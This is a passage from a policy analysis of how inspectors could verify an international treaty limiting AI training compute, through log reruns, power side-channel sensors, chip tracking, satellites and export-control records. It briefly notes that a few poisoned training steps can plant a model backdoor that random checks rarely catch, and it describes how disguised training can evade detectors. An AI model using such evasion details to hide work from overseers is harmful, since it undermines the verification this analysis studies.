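chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 per cent of the segments in a log are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false segment. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. A longer log requires hardly any more checks, unless inspectors want to detect a smaller fraction of false segments.

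A company that breaks a limit on computation has to falsify many of its records. The 10,000 chips in the example can do about 1.3 × 10^25 useful operations in a month, so a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take up nearly 8 per cent of that month's work. If the company logged that run as serving customers, about 40 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If reruns exposed only half of the false segments, inspectors would need about twice as many checks.

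### Why reruns do not match exactly

Inspectors cannot repeat a whole training run and expect to get the same model. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, even though both are valid. Repeating a few steps from a saved starting point with the same data does give the same result, except for tiny rounding differences.

Those differences arise because chips keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot store, so it is rounded back to −65,504 and the final sum is 0. Different chips add in different orders. Inspectors could ignore small discrepancies,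 but a dishonest company might then hide changes among them.

Badash and colleagues worked out how three Nvidia chip designs round and add, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Their method does not slow the original training, and the inspector only has to know which chip did the work. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of a model's computation, so inspectors would still need to reproduce the other operations and the traffic between chips.

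The company Gensyn made a complete training run exactly reproducible by fixing the order of every operation from the start. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s in about 30 days. Anyone can repeat any of the roughly 81,000 steps on a different kind of machine, including an Apple computer, and get an identical result. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Few companies in a race would accept that slowdown, but governments that had signed a treaty to slow AI development might.

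Donaghy and colleagues wanted every step to be repeatable because a few pieces of data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Random checks are poor at catching this. If only one of the 81,000 steps were false, 300 checks would have a 0.4 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling works much better for enforcing a rule about the amount of computation than a rule about what a model learns.

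A model's answers to customers also vary between runs. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with settings that should always give the same answer, produced 80 different outputs. But when a second party reruns a logged answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, over 98 per cent of the tokens match. That is close enough for the second party to detect, within 300 tokens, that a provider has secretly substituted a compressed version of its model.

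*Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 methods of governing inference. It rates counting the tokens in each request as ready to use, but mathematical proofs that a given computation produced a given answer as needing more research. Neither method would show why someone made the request. If a treaty stopped companies from using existing models for AI research, as MIRI's would probably now have to, inspectors might need to read some of the requests.

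### Measuring chips from outside

Sensors could help to find work that a company never logged. Training involves a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. They used the chips' own readings to tell the two apart. A government that controlled the software could fake those readings, so other researchers have tried sensors that belong to the inspectors.

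In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work for five seconds at a time. A classifier could use these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Its accuracy fell when they disguised the training, but they recovered most of the loss by improving the classifier. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, so a developer who evaded detection would still need more chips or more time.

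A classifier of this kind may miss a disguise that nobody thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by building a detector from examples of permitted work only, so that it would flag everything else. In a test on one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

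One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate. But if 10,000 chips each had a detector that raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. They would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time, which a large hidden training run ought to cause. The method also needs an initial recording of only permitted work. If the company trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector may later treat training as normal.

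A single meter on a whole datacentre would be simpler to install and guard. Thousands of chips training together alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It often missed disguised runs when given only five minutes of readings, but over a full day it caught at least 87 per cent of even the best-disguised ones. Nobody has yet tried it on a real datacentre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

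The amount of computation a facility has done is harder to determine than the kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that a facility could hide a great deal of work if it were checked by power readings alone, and considerably less if the declared work were also rerun.

If inspectors cannot account for 5 per cent of the work of 10,000 H100s, the gap is equivalent to 500 chips. Those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 46 days but would need almost 13 years to reach 10^26. Checks with this gap could therefore enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at this facility, but not MIRI's limit of 10^24.

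### How ready each method is

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips stay where they are, and staff and records agree with the declaration | Usable now |
| Powering chips off | Chips are doing nothing | Usable now |
| Limits on links between chips | Separate groups of chips are not training one large model together | Probably needs minor changes to existing equipment |
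| Sensors outside the chip | Activity resembles the declared work | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Recording network traffic | What data entered and left | Designed but not built |
| Rerunning logged work | Declared work ran as described | Works for small models, but needs a trusted datacentre |
| Security features built into chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Basic versions on sale, probably too weak to resist a government |
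| Offline licences | A chip has current permission to run | Needs more secure chips |

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use on-site inspectors, while only three would rerun declared work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors would be enough at first. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies, where they would question staff and read their messages, code and computing logs, using AI agents to help them search. Companies already keep most of these records.

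This would make it very hard for a company to cheat without its government's help. It would work less well against a government that is cheating too, because officials could keep false records and staff a secret project with loyal people. Inspectors would then need someone to make a mistake or decide to talk.

MIRI's draft would have operators switch off any chips that inspectors cannot account for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes the rest of the system reliable, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Switching chips off is a crude solution because idle chips earn nothing. Better checks are valuable largely because they would let owners keep such chips running.

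#### Limits on links between chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) presents limits on the links between chips as especially promising. Inspectors would not need to see any code. Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send out text. One full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. The paper suggests dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At one megabyte a second, a single update would take more than two days to leave the group, but text would still get through easily.

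A group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP alone in about six months, but would need about 50 years to reach 10^26. This method, too, works better with a high limit than with MIRI's. It will also become less effective if researchers find ways to train models with much less communication.

#### Security features and licences

The most direct evidence would come from the chips themselves. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing lets it run an agreed program on secret data and sign the result. With both, a chip could issue a certificate for each piece of work, naming the code, data and model it used. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing with Anthropic as a way to test a model without exposing secrets.

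Baker and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, so governments might have to replace millions of chips. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* added that confidential computing on the H100 worked on one chip at a time, so it could not verify a frontier training run across thousands of chips.

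Governments could instead attach a separate secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anybody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

Offline licences would use similar technology to enforce the rules. A chip would slow down unless it regularly received a signed permission, so chips that disappeared from a declared facility would soon become much less useful. But whoever signed the licences could also shut down a rival's datacentres. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which a country licenses its own chips and the other country can see every licence but cannot refuse one. The other country would then have warning of a violation, but could not use the licences to stop it.

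### Combining weak checks

Baker and colleagues propose combining methods into six layers. Three are technical: features built into chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A fully developed layer should be able to check compliance without the others.

If three layers each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3^3). In practice some failures would be related. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and poor security at one facility could let someone tamper with both its meters and its network devices. Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could start soon, but they expect that a government could get round the technical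 ones until researchers have done much more work on them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2025) that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in datacentres. They thought this would be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Governments would need new monitoring hardware and a datacentre whose machines all sides had inspected and trusted. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computing for rerunning a facility's work "a tall order", but it could be small, since about 100 chips would be enough to rerun 1 per cent of the work of a 10,000-chip facility.

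AI Frontiers' claim that a slowdown needs no new technology seems to contradict this, but AI Frontiers would let inspectors see a great deal. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that inspectors must check it without learning the secrets. Scher and Thiergart come close to reconciling the two positions, because they think physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Governments could therefore start checking datacentres soon if they were willing to show each other much more than they do now.

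### What inspectors would learn

Much of what inspectors need to know is also useful to a rival. To tell whether a training run has stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a facility has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, points out that the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which datacentres do military work. They could also show how a leading AI company organises its research.

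A good enough probe for detecting training might also let an inspector steal the model he is checking. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover a model's design, and even its weights.

Better analysis makes it easier both to catch cheating and to work out secrets from harmless-looking data. An analyst can learn little from a list of when chips were busy by itself, but might combine it with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power bills to work out when a company is preparing a new model. The other side can also keep the data and study it later with more capable AI, so a government has to guess what the records could reveal in ten years as well as today. If it responds by releasing less, inspectors have more doubts, and opponents of the treaty at home can use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks.

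Inspectors can reduce the problem by collecting only what they need. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 of their measurements. A meter on a whole building reveals less about any one chip, and a trusted datacentre could report only whether a segment matched. A proposal in War on the Rocks would also have the inspected country verify what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. Nobody has shown that such safeguards would work against a government's best analysts.

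AI Frontiers argues that the loss of secrecy matters little, because spies and hackers can already steal most of what AI companies know. That may be true of commercial research, but it is a weak argument for opening military datacentres, which governments guard much better. The harm from lost secrecy also depends on the treaty. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research, so inspectors would find few commercial secrets to take. MIRI's halt would restrict dangerous research, but inspectors who read a rival laboratory's code might take home the knowledge that the treaty was meant to contain.

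## Tracking chips and finding undeclared datacentres

Inspectors can check a declared facility as carefully as they like and still learn nothing about chips somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any stock of hardware large enough to break an agreement must be under the agreement's control. They divide the work into three tasks:

- keeping chips in monitored facilities from breaking the rules
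- making sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Most proposals concentrate on monitoring declared facilities. Only three of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would put inspectors in chip factories. One reason to track every new chip is that governments would then need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock could not grow afterwards.

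### Following new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, much as MIRI's draft would. They expect this to work at present because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. A factory for frontier AI chips is also too large and complex to build in secret. As a last resort, governments could stop production altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible and leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, which would be enormous if governments tried to stop TSMC from making AI chips.

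A register of chips would be worth much more if governments opened it before they signed a treaty. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth is steady, the total stock grows at the same rate, and the latest year's sales make up

1 − 1/2.5 = 60 per cent

of everything ever sold. A register opened one year before a treaty took effect would therefore cover 60 per cent of the world's AI compute on the first day, and one opened two years before would cover 84 per cent. Inspectors would still have to look for just as many older chips, but those would be a smaller part of the total.

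### Counting the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million existing chips worldwide. They call the units chips, but these are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates 1 million H100-equivalents with about 5 per cent of its total. Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to a company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

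It is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's ownership figures rely heavily on chipmakers' revenue, and its *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer. That customer may only assemble servers for somebody else. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch had identified the buildings that held only about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 per cent of the total.

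By September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, up from 15 per cent, according to its *AI data centers*. By November it listed 96 sites. Some of the increase probably comes from enormous new datacentres, which are easy to find. But a small research group with no power to inspect anything has nearly tripled its coverage, so the earlier figure was a poor guide to what governments could find if they tried.

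Coverage is worst in China, where the United States would most want it. Globaïa's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, because analysts can verify less about China from public sources. Customs records suggest that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States.

### What satellites can find

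Analysts recognise a datacentre from above mainly by its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100s, needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers but fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, provided nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for this exact figure is thin, because it comes from one classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

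If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site of this size reaches MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Even fast construction takes many months, so inspectors would have much longer to notice the building, but they would have to find it before it started operating. Smaller sites can also break a low limit.

| Site | Power | Detection by satellite, if nobody hides it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
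|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Reliable | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Reliable, but near the limit | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | No distinctive features | 231 days | 63 years |

The same arithmetic shows how complete a search has to be. One H100 does about 1.6 × 10^22 useful operations in a year, so reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year would take 63 hidden chips, or one in every 300,000 of a world stock of 20 million. Reaching 10^26 would take about 6,300 chips, or one in 3,000, and reaching 10^27 would take 63,000, or one in 300.

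No search could be thorough enough to miss only one chip in 300,000, so MIRI's limit has to rely on tracking, informants and the research ban to cover what satellites miss. Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a limit of 10^27, because a site with 63,000 H100s would draw about 63 megawatts. They would still not be enough alone, because Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

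### What other records add

Electricity records would help inspectors find undeclared datacentres if power companies cooperated. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 datacentres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. Some factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts day and night, so inspectors would need to visit to tell them apart from datacentres. If the threshold were 0.1 megawatts, the list of sites would include millions of ordinary businesses.

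Public documents can show what is inside a building. Epoch AI combines satellite pictures with planning permits, company statements and news reports. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computers at a Huawei datacentre in Inner Mongolia use 170 megawatts to supply 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Colossus 2, an American site with much newer chips, needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who knew only the Huawei site's power use, and assumed it had American chips like those at Colossus 2, would estimate its computing capacity at about two and a half times the actual figure. Conversely, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that nobody should rely on permits and company publications without pictures to check them against.

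Trade figures can reveal signs of chip smuggling that satellites would miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling or show where the chips are, but inspectors could use it to choose which trade route to investigate.

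People who work with hidden chips may also report them, especially for money. The American Senate has passed a bill that would give informants on chip smuggling between 10 and 30 per cent of any resulting fine, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. With fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars, a warehouse worker could receive tens of millions. Informants are less useful against small sites, since one with 100 chips might need only a few people, all of whom the owner trusts.

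### American export controls since 2022

The largest real-world test of chip tracking has been the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputing equipment and chipmaking machines to China. As Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* explains, earlier controls usually covered weapons and the goods needed to make them, and the United States had coordinated them with other countries. The 2022 controls were unilateral, covered ordinary commercial products and targeted one country.

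BIS spent the next four years closing gaps. In October 2023 it restricted some less capable chips and extended the licensing rules to more than 40 countries, to stop buyers there from passing chips on (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and capped the number of chips that many countries could receive. It would have been the closest thing yet to a global system for allocating chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

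#### Sales of the H200

In December 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with about the same peak speed as the H100 (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*). The rule that followed capped sales. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that the cap would allow about 900,000 chips (quoted in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that sales of three million in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

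Sales probably fell far short of these numbers. Beijing told Chinese technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia hardware to operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both governments have restricted this trade at some point, the United States because the chips would help China and China to avoid depending on them.

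#### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to datacentres that served Chinese customers.

A BIS rule of 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any datacentre, anywhere, that will give a company based in China more than a set amount of remote computing power. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. It sets the amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit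 operations a second, so it scores 16,000, and the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

which agrees with the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Datacentres must check who owns their customers, and those already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

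A treaty would need a rule like this one, because moving every chip into a declared facility achieves little if nobody checks who uses the chips. The limit of 750 H100s suits a treaty that restricts training above 10^26 FLOP better than one that restricts it above 10^24. That many chips would take eight and a half years to reach the higher threshold, but only a month to reach the lower one.

The legal basis for the rule is disputed. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Datacentre owners who built their business on the earlier advice may well go to court.

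### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch approached the number from both ends of the trade:

- Prosecutors and journalists have alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed, Epoch arrived at about 530,000.
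- Reporters have counted dealers in China and asked how much they sell. This led to an estimate of about 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but both rely on a lot of guesswork. For the first, Epoch assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. The true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The dealers are easier to observe because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though information about sellers' stocks is unreliable.

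Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the first, American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 went, and some may never have reached China.

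Treaty inspectors would compare the number of chips a company had bought with the number in its buildings, much as Nvidia did at Megaspeed. This is simple and effective, but it detects a loss only after it has happened. Inspectors would need to count often, and to track shipments closely enough to know who last had any missing chips.

The smuggled chips are about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and perhaps a third of China's. So the controls kept most chips out of China, but enough got through to make a large difference to Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors under Plan A to miss 1.5 per cent of all chips, about half the share already smuggled into China. But many of the smuggled chips are hidden only from the United States, and the Chinese government could find and declare them if it wanted to.

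### Checking where a chip is

A chip could also report where it is. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

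greatest distance = signal speed × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, servers close to its datacentre could confirm that it is in the region, but not that it is in the right building.

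Engineers have demonstrated this on H100s, which already have the identity feature. The method is much better at confirming that honest owners still have their chips than at finding lost ones. A chip that stops responding may have been moved, broken down or lost its connection, and inspectors would need to go and look to find out which.

Congress has been considering requiring something like this since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, but accounts of what it required differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from supporters of the bill, reports that it would mandate location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee chose a lighter version, which requires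 companies to check for smuggling but not to put location tracking in their chips.

The bill is now close to becoming law, along with two others. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it goes to. That would be a good start on a treaty's register, but it wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

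Importing countries have begun to keep records too. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exports and transfers of advanced American chips, as Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025) reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that datacentres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use.

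### Chips made in China

The United States cannot use its own rules to track chips that China designs and makes for itself, but there are relatively few of these. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could buy at home in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

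Even 4 per cent of Nvidia's output would be a lot of chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will gain about 30 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounted for about 65 per cent of recent shipments, so its part would be nearly 20 million, and 4 per cent of that is almost 800,000. This is a rough upper limit for Huawei, which may make far fewer, but a tenth of that number would be enough to reach 10^27 FLOP within a year. Inspectors would therefore need access to China's factories as much as to TSMC's, and only the Chinese government could grant it.

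### Pax Silica

The United States has also organised its partners into a group, Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. In June 2026 its members included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, India and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The newspaper's list did not include Taiwan or Malaysia. The group also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to check cargo and pre-approve trusted shippers for AI goods passing through Panama.

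Ten members signed a further declaration on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which commits the signatories to protecting sensitive technology together and setting up working groups. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not. The declaration itself does not create a chip register or provide for inspectors.

Pax Silica brings together many of the governments that a chip-tracking system would need, and customs officers who learn to check AI cargo for Pax Pass could later do the same for a treaty. But its members want to build more AI with less reliance on China, and Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, says governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". China would have little reason to trust a tracking system run by such a group.

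### Controls on a rival and controls by agreement

Under export controls, the country that receives the chips has no reason to help track them. China does not punish people who resell smuggled chips, and American officials cannot count servers in Shenzhen. If China had agreed to the limits, its customs service would record each arriving shipment and its power companies would report large users. Inspectors could then compare the records from both ends of every sale, as Epoch did with the Malaysian figures, and investigate any gap promptly.

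An agreement might also make smuggling less profitable. Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, because companies there cannot buy them legally. If Chinese companies could buy chips for declared facilities, most would not need smugglers. Inspectors could then concentrate on the remaining buyers, who would want chips for undeclared facilities.

Both sides would also have to open their own datacentres to inspection. Export controls don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, and those are the chips China would most want to count. American companies would have to accept the registers and location checks that Congress now wants for foreign buyers.

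Export controls also give China a strong reason to build a separate supply chain. Beijing is pushing Chinese chipmakers to meet up to 80 per cent of the country's demand. Nvidia, TSMC and the American government have no record of the chips that Chinese factories make in place of Nvidia's. The controls may therefore slow China for years but also leave more untracked chips for inspectors to find under a future treaty.

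A treaty would rely partly on records that the Chinese and American governments keep about themselves, and either could falsify them. Export controls do not depend on China's honesty, since the United States assumes that China wants the chips and tries to stop their sale. The smuggling figures mostly describe companies and dealers evading a foreign government, so they probably exaggerate how many chips would leak if both governments were trying to stop smuggling. They are little help in estimating how many chips a government could hide if it decided to cheat.

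## Whether limits on computation will keep working

The number of hidden chips required to break an agreement depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs, and that amount keeps falling. Each year researchers find better training methods and data, and reach the same capability with fewer operations. This algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute threshold, because a capability that took a training run over the limit one year may take only a run under it two years later.

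In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train the same small language model to the same standard as fast as they can on a machine with eight H100s. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 improvements, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is nearly sixfold a year over roughly two years (√33 ≈ 5.7), although some of the gain probably comes from keeping the chips busier, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

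### How fast a threshold decays

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also estimate a gain of about sixfold a year, across the whole field. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale of capability, which makes it possible to compare how much computation equally capable models needed at different dates. If the gain stays constant, then

years until a limit is out of date = log(computation needed now ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly gain)

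A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would therefore take 10^24 in log 100 ÷ log 6, or about 2.6 years.

The last column of the table shows when 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could match today's 10^26 FLOP run with a year of training. They do about 2.5 × 10^23 useful operations in a year, so training would have to become 400 times more efficient.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^24 | 16 H100s are enough |
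|---|---|---|---|
| 36-fold | Sixfold, if AI doubles the pace of research | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Sixfold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 2.4-fold | Sixfold, if scarcer chips halve the pace | 5.1 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.2-fold | Sixfold, if a research ban cuts the pace to a tenth | 26 years | 33 years |

A pause of a year or two could rely on a fixed limit under most of these assumptions. A thirty-year halt could do so only under those in the last row, which include a very effective research ban.

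The first row is no longer far-fetched. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a range of 1.3 to three times. It thinks AI's own research work probably explains most of the acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities also rise when companies use more computation, so this does not prove that algorithms are improving twice as fast.

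The sixfold figure is uncertain, partly because people disagree about what to count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever larger clusters running efficiently takes a lot of engineering. That work makes bigger training runs possible, but it doesn't show up as progress when you only compare operations with results. Conversely, some apparent progress comes from distilling stronger models, and some comes from data. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, Gopher, a 2021 model, matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation, and its published methods don't obviously explain why. If better data explains much of the gain, a ban on algorithm research would miss part of the progress it was meant to stop.

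### What Anthropic disclosed

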